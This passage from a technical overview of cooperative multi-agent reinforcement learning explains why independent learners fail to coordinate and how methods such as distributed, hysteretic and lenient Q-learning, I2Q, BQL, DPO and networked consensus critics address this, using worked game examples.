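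**Non-stationarity** can cause problems even if no action is shadowed. Claus and Boutilier use a simpler game in which two agents each have two actions and receive a reward of 10 if they choose matching ones and nothing otherwise. Suppose one agent currently prefers the first action and the other prefers the second. Both find that switching would increase their reward, but if they switch at the same time, their actions still do not match. Each agent's estimate was accurate for its partner's earlier policy, but that policy has changed by the time the agent acts on the estimate.

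In general, independent Q-learning may never converge, and Amato describes which assumptions would guarantee convergence as an open question. For repeated games with a single state, Claus and Boutilier proved that the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if they keep trying every action, reduce their learning rates suitably and explore less and less. The proof relies on every agent's exploration fading, so that each agent's environment eventually stops changing. It does not establish which equilibrium they reach, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful in complicated games.

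Even agents with correct values can fail to coordinate when several joint policies are equally good. In the matching game, each agent could learn that either of its actions earns 10 if its partner chooses the right action. Its table would then contain two equal values, and it could not tell from them which action its partner will choose. If both agents break the tie at random, they earn nothing half the time. Amato points out that individual values cannot solve this because they don't include which actions belong together.

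In practice, independent learners often solve this coordination problem by chance. When Claus and Boutilier ran the matching game 100 times with fading exploration, the learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half the trials. Early luck made one action look slightly better, so the agents played it more, which strengthened the preference. The same feedback leads the agents to a poor equilibrium in the Climb Game.

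### Old experience in a replay buffer

Q-learning with a neural network usually stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains repeatedly on samples from it. This works for a single agent because an old step is still a valid example of how the environment behaves. For an independent learner, an old step shows how the environment behaved under the partners' old policies. Jiang and colleagues describe such data as both obsolete and non-stationary.

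Suppose that agent 1 in the Climb Game used to play at random but now plays $u_1$ 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two actions 10 per cent of the time. Agent 2 would now earn 5.8 on average from $u_1$ and 0.5 from $u_3$. But if half of the samples for each action in agent 2's buffer come from when agent 1 played at random, the averages in the buffer are as follows.

| Agent 2's action | Old partner | Current partner | Average in the buffer |
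|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $u_1$ | −6.3 | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| $u_2$ | −5.7 | −22.7 | −14.2 |
| $u_3$ | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Agent 2 would keep choosing $u_3$ even though its partner is now ready to cooperate, whereas an agent that learned only from recent rounds would switch.

Foerster and colleagues proposed fingerprints in 2017 to keep old data without mixing it up with new data. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the method adds the training iteration and exploration rate at the time of each experience to the network's input. The network can then learn that $u_1$ was worth −6.3 early in training and is worth 5.8 now. When the agent acts, it enters the current iteration and exploration rate to get the current value.

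The two numbers in a fingerprint indicate how far training has progressed, not what the partners do, so they are informative only if the partners' policies change fairly smoothly over the run. Fingerprints also do not prevent action shadowing, because even a perfectly up-to-date value of $u_1$ is −6.3 when the partner plays at random.

Replay causes a second problem, which Amato emphasises. Agents that learn from each episode as it happens all learn from the same events. With separate replay buffers, one agent may be learning from an early episode while its partner learns from a recent one, and their policies can change in incompatible ways. Some early methods worked better without replay.

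### Why observing partners' actions helped so little

In the matching game, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners, which might be expected to avoid these failures, did only slightly better than independent learners over 50 rounds, averaged across 100 trials.

The reason lies in how these agents used their joint values. Besides learning the joint values $Q(a_i, a_{-i})$, a joint-action learner counts how often each partner has played each action. With a single partner, it then values its own action by

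$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i})\, \Pr(a_{-i}),$$

where $\Pr(a_{-i})$ comes from the counts. This is nearly the same average that an independent learner reaches directly from its rewards. In the Climb Game, a joint-action learner could know all nine payoffs exactly, including the 11, and would still value $u_1$ at −6.3 against a random partner.

The counts can even slow an agent's response to a change in its partner's behaviour. Suppose agent 1 has seen its partner play $u_3$ a thousand times and the partner then switches permanently to $u_2$. Agent 1 expects to gain by following only once it believes that $u_2$ has a probability above 5/6, which takes another 5,000 rounds with a simple count. Claus and Boutilier report that counting only recent rounds helped in initial experiments.

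Claus and Boutilier also tested exploration strategies that make better use of the values of joint actions. In their penalty game, two joint actions give a reward of 10 and a safe one gives 2, but the agents receive a penalty $k$ if they aim for different joint actions worth 10.

| | Agent 1 plays $a_0$ | Agent 1 plays $a_1$ | Agent 1 plays $a_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent 2 plays $b_0$** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
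| **Agent 2 plays $b_1$** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays $b_2$** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

With a partner that acts uniformly at random, the outer actions have an expected payoff of $(10 + k)/3$ and the middle one $2/3$, so if the penalty $k$ is below −8, the outer actions look worse than the middle one even though they can earn 10. In the experiments, agents became less likely to reach a payoff of 10 as the penalty grew.

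With $k = -10$, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes led to a payoff of 10 and sometimes to 2. Claus and Boutilier then had agents value each action by its best possible payoff with a cooperative partner. The penalty no longer hid the value of the two outer actions, but these were now tied, so the agents kept choosing different ones and performed poorly. When the agents also weighted each action by the probability that the partner would match it, they reached a payoff of 10 every time. These were preliminary trials in one small game, but they show that joint information was useful once the rule for choosing actions used it.

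Joint values also take longer to learn, because there are more of them. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent and centralised Q-learning for predators that chase prey on small grids. The clearest benefit came from joint execution, in which the predators choose their moves together. On a 5×5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, joint execution cut the average capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7, with an improvement in all ten repetitions. In most other settings on that grid it made little difference, and in one, capture took 5.7 steps longer.

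The benefit did not carry over to an 8×8 grid. In 80 to 94 per cent of the situations the predators encountered there, they had never tried the joint action ranked best in their own table, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the smaller grid. The entries that mattered in the larger team table were therefore mostly guesses, which is a plausible reason for the difference, though the grids differ in other ways too.

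### Hunters that ignore each other

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) shows what independent learners lose over longer tasks. In its experiment, hunters learned to catch prey that moved at random on a grid. Each hunter could move in four directions and could see the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited range, but not the other hunter. A capture earned a reward, and every other move incurred a small penalty.

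In the joint tasks, a capture needed two hunters, each either in the prey's cell or next to it. Both hunters took part in every capture, so they effectively had a shared reward. Tan compared three kinds of hunter in runs of 10,000 trials:

- independent hunters, which observed only the prey;
- hunters that also observed their partner's relative position when it was within range;
- hunters that observed their partner and also told each other where they were and what they saw.

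With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for the nearest one, which worked only if both happened to chase the same prey. Their capture times kept fluctuating instead of settling at a good level. Hunters that observed their partner learned more slowly at first because they had many more situations to learn about, but by the end they needed far fewer steps than the independent hunters. Hunters that also exchanged information did even better.

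The independent hunters were slower even with a single prey, where heading straight for it might seem enough. Tan infers that hunters aware of their partner's position learned better ways to approach the prey.

The better hunters had extra information when they acted, as well as when they learned, and an independent learner that could see its partner would have had the same advantage. The joint tasks therefore measure the value of richer observations more than that of centralised training, although the results are often taken as evidence that independent learning fails at teamwork.

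Tan used a different task, in which one hunter could catch the prey alone, to test sharing that affects only learning. The hunters used a common policy, averaged their policies at intervals, or passed on the full record of a successful hunt. All three methods sped up learning, but none led to better final performance than independent hunters achieved. Tan did not test these methods in a task that needs two hunters.

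Sharing Q-values can also hurt performance. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov had agents travel across a 20×20 grid to collect rewards that appeared and expired at random. Agents that shared one set of Q-values outperformed independent agents when each had its own grid, but did much worse than independent agents when they all shared one grid. Berenji and Vengerov attribute this to a loss of diversity, because identical agents tend to pursue the same rewards while agents that have learned different habits spread out.

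### When separate learning equals joint learning

The strongest theoretical argument for independent learners concerns policy-gradient methods. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved that when each agent in a team follows its own gradient, the team takes exactly the same steps as a central algorithm that follows the gradient for the whole team.

The proof uses the product form of a decentralised joint policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and only one term in that sum depends on the parameters $\theta_k$ of agent $k$:

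$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \nabla_{\theta_k} \sum_{i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(a_k \mid h_k).$$

After an episode, a central algorithm would therefore change agent $k$'s parameters by

$$\Delta \theta_k = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \sum_{\tau \le t} \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(a_{k,\tau} \mid h_{k,\tau}).$$

The second sum contains only agent $k$'s own actions and histories, and all agents receive the same reward, so agent $k$ can calculate the expression without knowing what its partners observed, what they did or that they exist. Together, the agents' separate updates form a single gradient ascent step on the team's expected return.

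Each agent's change is then part of the same joint step, so its partners' learning is no longer a disturbance. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, the team converges to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change can improve. The agents must learn from the same episodes, update simultaneously and use experience from their current policies, so the argument does not cover old samples from a replay buffer. It also does not cover independent Q-learning.

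Peshkin and colleagues first tried the method on a game in which one agent chooses between a safe route, worth 5, and a risky one. On the risky route, the team gains 10 if both agents then choose the same action and loses 10 otherwise. At first, the agents typically moved towards the safe route, but their policies always left some probability of taking the risky one. This gave the second agent a slight incentive to commit to one action there, and once it did, the risky route became the better choice. In all ten runs, the team's payoff ended close to 10.

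They then tested two learners against each of three fixed opponents in a small soccer game on a 6×5 grid. Each learner observed the four neighbouring cells and who had the ball. The pair learned to use passing well, and did significantly worse against two of the opponents when the pass action was removed. They also outperformed a central Q-learner that received both agents' observations, though the Q-learner's results varied widely between runs. That comparison does not isolate the effect of central training, because the gradient learners also used stochastic policies and a different algorithm. When the central Q-learner could observe the full state, it appeared to learn the best joint policy.

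The theorem does not guarantee how quickly the method converges, and a local optimum may be far from the best joint policy. Peshkin and colleagues show that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any change by one agent alone lowers the payoff, is a local optimum for this method. The joint action $(u_2, u_2)$ in the Climb Game is a strict Nash equilibrium, so a team can get stuck there with a payoff of 7. Some local optima are not equilibria, because one agent could still do better alone by making a large change to its policy. A method that takes small steps may never find that change.

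Following the joint gradient does not prevent action shadowing either. If both agents start the Climb Game by choosing actions at random, their average payoff is about −3.4. The gradient makes an action more likely if its value is above that average and less likely if below. For agent 2, $u_1$ has a value of −6.3 and becomes less likely, while $u_3$ has a value of 1.7 and becomes more likely. A central computer that knew the entire payoff table and followed the same gradient would take the same step.

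## How can agents learn to cooperate without a central trainer?

When two agents happen to play $(u_1, u_1)$ in the Climb Game, both receive 11, so each has evidence that $u_1$ can yield a high reward. Independent learners lose this evidence because they average the 11 with every bad result that $u_1$ has produced. Strict decentralised methods change the learning rule to make better use of the same information. Networked methods let agents exchange messages, which matters most when each agent has a reward that the others cannot see.

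Almost all guarantees in this area assume that every agent observes the full state. Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm guaranteed to reach the best joint policy when agents see only part of it.

### Keeping the best result

Lauer and Riedmiller proposed distributed Q-learning in 2000. Agent $i$ updates its values by

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{ Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b) \right\},$$

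so an estimate can rise but never fall. As Amato explains, partners make mistakes during training because they are exploring or have not yet learned good policies. The rule ignores those mistakes and learns from the partners' best behaviour.

Suppose both agents start the Climb Game with every estimate at zero.

1. Both play $u_3$ and the team receives 5. Each agent raises its estimate for $u_3$ to 5.
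2. Agent 1 plays $u_1$, agent 2 plays $u_2$ and the team loses 30. Both estimates stay at zero.
3. Both play $u_1$ and the team receives 11. Each agent raises its estimate for $u_1$ to 11.
4. Agent 1 plays $u_2$, agent 2 plays $u_1$ and the team loses 30 again. Agent 2 still values $u_1$ at 11.

With enough exploration, agent 1's estimates for the three actions reach 11, 7 and 6, and agent 2's reach 11, 7 and 5. Each estimate is the action's payoff when the other agent chooses the best response to it, so both agents choose $u_1$. The starting estimates must be low, because an estimate that began at 20 would stay there.

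This solves action shadowing, but the agents still have to find the good joint action. If both play at random, they play $(u_1,u_1)$ in one round out of nine and will almost certainly do so within 50 rounds. If both already prefer $u_3$ and choose at random only a tenth of the time, they play $(u_1,u_1)$ about once in 900 rounds.

Distributed Q-learning needs a further rule when several joint actions are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint actions give a reward of 10, so each agent ends up with two actions valued at 10 and could choose one that doesn't match the other agent's choice. Each agent therefore also stores a policy, which it changes only when a result beats its previous best. If the agents first receive 10 from $(a_0,b_0)$, both store their part of that joint action in the same round. A later 10 from $(a_2,b_2)$ is no improvement, so neither agent switches.

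With this addition, the agents converge to an optimal joint policy in any deterministic task where they all observe the state. They need no information about each other's actions.

### When luck looks like cooperation

The guarantee fails once chance affects the results. Suppose $(u_2,u_2)$ gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. Its average is still 7, so $(u_1,u_1)$, which gives 11, is still the best choice. But after receiving 14 once, both distributed Q-learners value $u_2$ at 14 and keep playing it, averaging 7 instead of 11.

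The agents cannot tell a partner's good choice from good luck. They should average over chance and take the maximum only over their partners' actions. Amato points out that doing this directly requires observing those actions, which strict decentralised training does not allow.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ for results better than expected and a smaller rate $\beta$ for results worse than expected:

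$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0,\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an agent values $u_1$ at 11 and then receives a reward of $-30$, a $\beta$ of 0.01 lowers the estimate to 10.59, while an independent learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower it to 6.9. Setting $\beta = \alpha$ gives independent Q-learning, and setting $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ gives distributed Q-learning.

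Against a partner that plays at random, an estimate settles roughly where upward and downward corrections balance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the balance for $u_1$ is

$$0.1\,(11 - q) = 0.01\,\big[(q - 0) + (q + 30)\big],$$

which gives $q \approx 6.7$. The same calculation for agent 2's other actions gives the last column below.

| Agent 2's action | Independent | Distributed | Hysteretic |
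|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $u_1$ | −6.3 | 11 | 6.7 |
| $u_2$, if $(u_2,u_2)$ always pays 7 | −5.7 | 7 | 4.8 |
| $u_2$, if $(u_2,u_2)$ pays 14 or 0 | −5.7 | 14 | 6.1 |
| $u_3$ | 1.7 | 5 | 4.2 |

Hysteretic Q-learning ranks $u_1$ first in both versions of the game, but only because $\beta$ is between about 7 and 14 per cent of $\alpha$. Above that range, agent 1 would prefer $u_3$, as an independent learner does, and below it, agent 2 would prefer $u_2$ in the random version. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs can't work out this range in advance.

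Lenient Q-learning (Wei and Luke, 2016) makes an agent less optimistic as training proceeds. Each state-action pair has a temperature $T$ that starts high and falls every time the agent updates that pair. The agent always learns from a result that is better than expected, but ignores a worse one with probability $1 - e^{-KT}$, where $K$ is a constant. When $KT = 2$, it ignores 86 per cent of worse results; by the time $KT$ has fallen to 0.1, it ignores about 10 per cent. The agent therefore disregards most bad results while its partners are exploring, and its estimates become more realistic later.

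Amato reports that lenient Q-learning can outperform hysteretic Q-learning, but it requires storing and updating all the temperatures. This takes more memory and computation when agents act on histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. A rarely visited history also keeps a high temperature, so its estimated value may stay too high.

Both methods have versions for neural networks. The hysteretic version is also designed to keep partners from learning from different periods in their replay buffers. Each agent stores its experience by episode and time step, and all agents use the same random seeds, so they sample the same moments without exchanging data. Likelihood Q-learning, a later method, estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average. A low return that is unlikely under this distribution suggests that a partner was exploring,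 so the agent learns less from it.

### Learning from ideal transitions

Hysteretic and lenient learners have no general guarantee of convergence. Jiang and Lu (2022), in *I2Q*, obtain one for deterministic tasks by changing the transitions from which an agent learns. They define ideal transition probabilities as those that agent $i$ would experience if its partners always made the best reply to its action:

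$$P\big(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i)\big), \qquad \pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i) = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $Q$ is the optimal joint value. These probabilities do not change as the partners learn, so ordinary Q-learning on them converges. The value of each action becomes $\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$. If there is only one optimal joint policy, each agent's highest-valued action is its own part of that policy.

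Finding the ideal transitions is difficult when an agent cannot observe its partners' actions. In a deterministic task, the next state contains enough information to find them, and I2Q uses it to do so in three steps.

1. The agent learns the value of moving from one state to another, whichever joint action caused the move:

$$Q_i^{ss}(s,s') = r + \gamma \max_{s'' \in \mathcal{N}(s')} Q_i^{ss}(s',s''),$$

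   where $\mathcal{N}(s')$ is the set of states that can follow $s'$.

2. For each of its own actions, it finds the next state with the highest such value among those that the action can lead to.
3. It performs Q-learning as if that state always followed the action.

In a version of the box task where pushes never fail and both robots observe the state, a robot that pushes the large box may or may not move it, depending on what its partner does. The state with the box closer to the goal has the higher value, so I2Q treats that state as the result of pushing.

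I2Q can also reuse experience from early in training, because the value of moving between two states does not depend on the partner's policy at the time. But it needs rewards that are determined by the states before and after a step, so in the Climb Game each joint action would have to lead to a different next state.

Jiang and Lu deal with multiple optimal policies by adding a small random bonus to the reward for each transition, which makes ties unlikely. If each bonus is at most $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the team loses at most $\varepsilon$ in return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an acceptable loss of 1, each bonus can be at most 0.01. All agents must use the same bonuses, so they have to agree on them before training.

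For tasks with chance, Jiang and Lu prove only a limit on the error. If $p$ is the probability that the predicted next state really follows when the partners reply optimally, and $\Delta r$ is the range of possible rewards, the error in the agent's values is at most

$$\frac{\Delta r}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p}$$

for the worst pair of state and action. The first fraction is the full range of possible values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is already half that range when $p = 0.99$, and 96 per cent of it when $p = 0.81$. The theorem therefore says little about tasks with much randomness, though the actual error may be far smaller.

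Jiang and Lu tested the method on generated games that closely match the theory's assumptions. Each game had two agents with three actions each and random rewards between −1 and 1. They used 100 games for each length from three to six stages and trained the agents four times on every game. Training lasted up to 100,000 steps for the shortest games and a million for the longest. Independent Q-learning failed to converge to the optimal policies, and its results varied widely. I2Q performed better at every length.

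I2Q also outperformed its baselines in harder tests, including simulated robots and StarCraft battles. Some of these tests involved randomness or gave agents only partial observations. No method in the experiments used parameter sharing, so the agents learned separately.

*Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to tasks with chance. Its method, BQL, uses the update

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{ Q_i(s,a_i),\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P_i}\!\left[ r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b) \right] \right\},$$

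where $\tilde P_i$ is a randomly selected set of transition probabilities that the agent could face. Each policy its partners might follow produces one such set. BQL averages over chance first and then keeps the best average, whereas distributed Q-learning keeps the best single result.

In the random Climb Game, agent 2 would value $u_2$ at 7, the average of the 14s and 0s, when agent 1 always plays $u_2$, and would value $u_1$ at 11 when agent 1 always plays $u_1$. Both agents would therefore choose $u_1$. However, agent 2 needs many rounds in which agent 1's policy stays the same to calculate the 7, because an average over one lucky round would again be 14.

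Jiang and colleagues report that BQL converges to the optimal joint policy if the agent can sample every possible set of transition probabilities. This would require a separate buffer of experience for each set. The neural-network version uses a single buffer to reduce the data needed and relies on the buffer's changing contents to supply different samples, so their convergence proof does not directly cover it.

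### Taking turns and standing still

Another approach is to have agents take turns learning, as in *MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), so that each can find its best response while its partners' policies stay fixed.

Turn-taking converges to a Nash equilibrium, but in the Climb Game this is often not the best one. If agent 1 starts with $u_3$, the agents move to $(u_2,u_2)$ by the same route as Claus and Boutilier's independent learners. They also end at $(u_2,u_2)$ if agent 1 starts with $u_2$, and reach the best equilibrium, $(u_1,u_1)$, only if agent 1 starts with $u_1$.

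The guarantee also requires each agent to collect new experience at every turn. Jiang and colleagues call this inefficient and note that the neural-network version reuses old data instead, which violates the condition the proof depends on.

Amato counts methods in which agents take turns learning as CTDE, because someone has to coordinate the turns. His objection is strongest if each agent learns until it converges, since someone must then announce that its turn is over. A timetable fixed in advance would need only synchronised clocks, which is close to the simultaneous updates he accepts in ordinary decentralised methods. He mentions I2Q and BQL in the same discussion, but I2Q's agents all learn at once and exchange nothing.

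Decentralised Q-learning, which Arslan and Yüksel published in 2016, does not require agents to take turns. Training runs in long phases, during which all policies stay fixed while each agent learns the values of its own actions. At the end of a phase, an agent that is playing a best response keeps its policy. Any other agent keeps its policy with some probability and otherwise switches to a random one.

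This tendency to keep the current policy, called inertia, helps in Claus and Boutilier's matching game, where mismatched agents that switch at the same time remain mismatched. If each agent keeps its policy half the time, exactly one switches in half of the phases, so the pair matches after two phases on average.

Jiang and colleagues explain that the method converges to an equilibrium if, from any starting point, a series of best responses by single agents leads to one. Tasks with a shared reward meet this condition, because each best response raises the team's return and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

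The phases still have to start and end together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) removes this requirement, letting each agent follow its own schedule as long as the phases are long enough and similar enough in length. The proof shows that the agents will repeatedly go through periods in which none of them changes policy and all have time to learn a good response. With more agents, someone changes policy more often, so the minimum phase length in the proof grows in proportion to the number of agents. The method answers Amato's objection to turn-taking because it needs no shared timetable, but it still guarantees only an equilibrium.

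*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) aims to find the best joint policy, even when outcomes are partly random. Its agents observe the state but not each other's actions. Each agent compares its current values with those from recent phases to judge whether its policy is optimal for the team. If the policy seems optimal, the agent rarely changes it. Otherwise, the agent searches much more actively and sometimes picks a policy at random.

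The paper first analyses an idealised version in which agents can tell whether their joint policy is optimal. Let $g_i$ be the small probability that agent $i$ experiments when it is, $\kappa_i$ the probability that it picks a random policy when it is not, and $m_i$ the number of policies available to it. In the long run, the team plays an optimal joint policy for at least this share of the time:

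$$1 - \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i + \prod_i (\kappa_i/m_i)}.$$

In the Climb Game, where each agent has three policies, the share is at least 93 per cent with $\kappa_i = 0.5$ and $g_i = 0.001$. But the product shrinks rapidly as the team grows. For ten agents with three policies each, it is about one in 60 million, so finding the best joint policy by random choice could take about 60 million phases. The guarantee is stronger than MA2QL's, but it may have little practical value for large teams.

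### Limiting how far policies move

Policy-gradient agents can all learn at once if each changes its policy only a little. In the matching game, if agent 1 plays the first action 90 per cent of the time and agent 2 plays it 10 per cent of the time, they match in 18 per cent of rounds and earn 1.8 on average. Either agent could raise this to 9 by always playing the action the other usually plays, but if both switched this way at once, they would never match and would earn nothing. If each moves only ten percentage points towards the other's usual action, the average rises to 3.2.

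Decentralised policy optimisation, or DPO, which Su and Lu proposed in 2022, turns this into a general rule. As Jiang and colleagues present it, the change in the team's expected return satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \frac{1}{N} L_i(\pi_i) - M\sqrt{D_i} - C D_i \right].$$

$L_i$ estimates how much agent $i$'s new policy would gain if its partners kept their old ones. $D_i$ is the largest KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the agent's old and new policies in any state. $M$ and $C$ are constants. The two penalties account for the risk that simultaneous policy changes will interfere with each other.

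Each bracket contains only one agent's policy, so each agent can maximise its own bracket. Keeping the old policy makes the bracket zero, so the best new policy makes it at least zero. The team's return therefore cannot fall, even though no agent knows how the others have changed.

The constants are so large that agents following the rule exactly would take tiny steps. In practice, DPO uses penalties that adapt during training and replaces the largest divergence across states with the average. These changes make learning faster, but the proof applies less directly to the resulting algorithm.

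Steady improvement does not ensure a good final policy either. In the Climb Game, a team at $(u_2,u_2)$ can satisfy the rule forever by staying there. Among value-based methods, BQL is guaranteed to reach the optimal joint policy, but Jiang and colleagues list finding a strictly decentralised policy-gradient method that does so as an open problem.

### Sharing critics over a network

All these strict methods rely on the shared reward. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 algorithms cover the case where each agent observes only its own reward and the goal is to maximise the long-run average reward across the team.

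Every agent $i$ has its own policy, with parameters $\theta^i$, and its own copy of a critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega^i)$, with parameters $\omega^i$. The critic estimates the value of a joint action to the whole team. At each step, the first algorithm does the following.

1. The agents act. Each observes the new state and everyone's actions, and receives its private reward $r^i$.
2. Each agent updates $\mu^i$, a running average of its own rewards, and calculates the error in its critic:

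$$\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',\mathbf{a}';\omega^i) - Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega^i).$$

3. It corrects its critic with this error, which gives provisional parameters $\tilde\omega^i = \omega^i + \beta_\omega\,\delta^i\,\nabla_\omega Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega^i)$.
4. It updates its own policy, making an action more likely if the critic values it above the agent's usual mix of actions, given what the partners did.
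5. It sends $\tilde\omega^i$ to its neighbours and replaces its critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

$$\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\omega^j.$$

Step 5 is the consensus update. Each agent's private reward shifts its critic towards estimating that agent's own return, and repeated averaging combines these shifts into an estimate for the whole team.

Suppose three agents stand in a line and hold the values 3, 0 and 6 for one parameter, and each can communicate only with the agents next to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest Metropolis weights. For each pair of neighbours, these take the larger of the two agents' numbers of neighbours and add 1. Each agent then gives the other's value a weight of 1 divided by that total. The middle agent has two neighbours, so both links have a weight of 1/3. Each end agent gives its own value the remaining 2/3.

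| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| After one round | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 2.33 | 3 | 3.67 |

The values approach 3, the mean of the starting values, although the end agents never communicate directly. If each agent instead averaged its own value equally with its neighbours' values, the first round would give 1.5, 3 and 3. The mean would fall to 2.5 because the middle agent has more neighbours and would therefore have too much influence.

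In the real algorithm, the critics keep learning between rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for fixed policies, all critics converge with probability 1 to the parameters that a single learner would reach if it could see the average reward. When the policies also learn, the policies converge to a stable point, which is close to a local optimum if the critics' approximation is accurate.

The proof assumes that:

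- every agent observes the state and the joint action;
- rewards stay within fixed limits, every action always has some probability, and the policies allow the team to keep returning to every state;
- critics are linear, meaning that they add up fixed features of the state and joint action with learned weights;
- the network is connected on average over time, though individual links may fail;
- critics learn on a faster timescale than policies, so the policies seem almost fixed to them.

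Requiring linear critics is a significant restriction. Averaging the parameters of two linear critics also averages their predictions, but this is not generally true of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues allow neural networks in their algorithms, but their convergence proof does not cover them.

In the second algorithm, the agents share a model of the average reward and a value for each state. They can update without waiting for the next joint action, but they have more parameters to send.

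### A networked version of MADDPG

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) tries a similar approach without giving every agent the state. It adapts MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics receive every agent's observations and actions during training. In the adapted version, each critic receives every agent's actions but only its own agent's observations. To estimate future values, each agent predicts the others' actions with a network that outputs actions for the whole team.

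The project compared the original MADDPG with three decentralised versions. In the first, agents shared no information about their critics. In the second, called hard consensus, they averaged their critics' parameters, as in the 2018 method. The third, called soft consensus, kept each agent's critic separate but added a penalty for differing from its neighbours' critics.

The agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With two or three agents, the original MADDPG achieved the best final scores. With four or five, all methods reached about the same score, and MADDPG took longer. With ten, MADDPG and hard consensus were unstable, although MADDPG was improving when training ended. The other two versions stayed stable.

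Sharing critics brought no clear benefit, as neither networked version outperformed the one without a network. When Bolliger and colleagues strengthened the sharing by raising the total weight on neighbours from 0.1 to 5 per cent, learning slowed. Hard consensus became unstable with three agents and failed to converge with more, while soft consensus performed better. With ten agents, connecting them in a circle worked about as well as connecting every agent to every other.

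The task may explain why sharing did not help. All agents received the same reward, so each critic could already learn the team's value from its own data. The critics also took different observations as input, whereas all critics in the 2018 method estimate the same function of the same state. The agents learned effective policies only in teams of two or three, so the similar scores of larger teams are not evidence that decentralised training matches MADDPG at coordination. A task with private rewards would be a better test of networked training.

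Researchers now treat communication between neighbours as a normal part of decentralised training. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define decentralised multi-agent learning as learning in which agents exchange parameters directly. They contrast it with federated reinforcement learning, in which agents keep their data but usually send parameters to a central server for averaging. The server simplifies coordination, but it is the kind of central component that networked methods are meant to avoid.

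### What the messages cost

In networked training, agents exchange many messages instead of relying on a central computer. Bolliger and colleagues used neural networks with five hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 262,000 weights between the hidden layers alone. At four bytes per weight, one critic takes up about a megabyte. If agents exchanged critics 100,000 times during training, each link would carry about 100 gigabytes in each direction. Exchanging small linear critics would require far less data.

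In *F2A2*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2020) argue that limited bandwidth prevents earlier networked methods from working with large teams. Their method reduces communication by having agents learn models of one another, so an agent can estimate some information instead of receiving it. In particle simulations and StarCraft II, the method performed competitively with centralised methods.

Information also takes time to spread. In the line of three agents, the disagreement between the ends halves in less than two rounds. In a line of ten with the same kind of weights, the disagreement that fades most slowly takes about 21 rounds to halve. Agents at opposite ends may therefore train their policies on noticeably different critics, especially if the critics change quickly. Extra links reduce the delay but increase the number of messages.

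Removing the central controller eliminates one target for attack, but consensus creates another weakness because agents accept their neighbours' parameters without checking them. A single faulty or dishonest agent can therefore determine what all the critics learn. If agent 3 in the line keeps sending 6 and ignores everyone else, the other two values go to 2 and 3, then to 2.33 and 3.67, and eventually converge to 6.

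The messages can also reveal private rewards. Agent 1 in the line receives parameters only from agent 2. If agent 2 knows the averaging weights, it can work out agent 1's critic after each round of averaging, and agent 1's next message then shows how its latest reward changed that critic. Agent 2 already knows the state and everyone's actions, so if it also knows the learning rates and agent 1's initial reward average, it can calculate that reward.

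## How does centralised training use the extra information?

Most CTDE methods belong to one of two families. Value factorisation methods learn a local value function for each agent by fitting a combination of these functions to the team's results. Centralised critic methods learn a separate joint value and use it to train a policy for each agent. In both families, each agent's trained network takes only that agent's history as input.

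### VDN: a sum of local values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest kind of factorisation, known as VDN. It approximates the joint value by a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

Training works as follows.

1. The agents act on their own local values, with some exploration. The trainer stores everyone's actions and observations, along with the shared reward, in one replay buffer.
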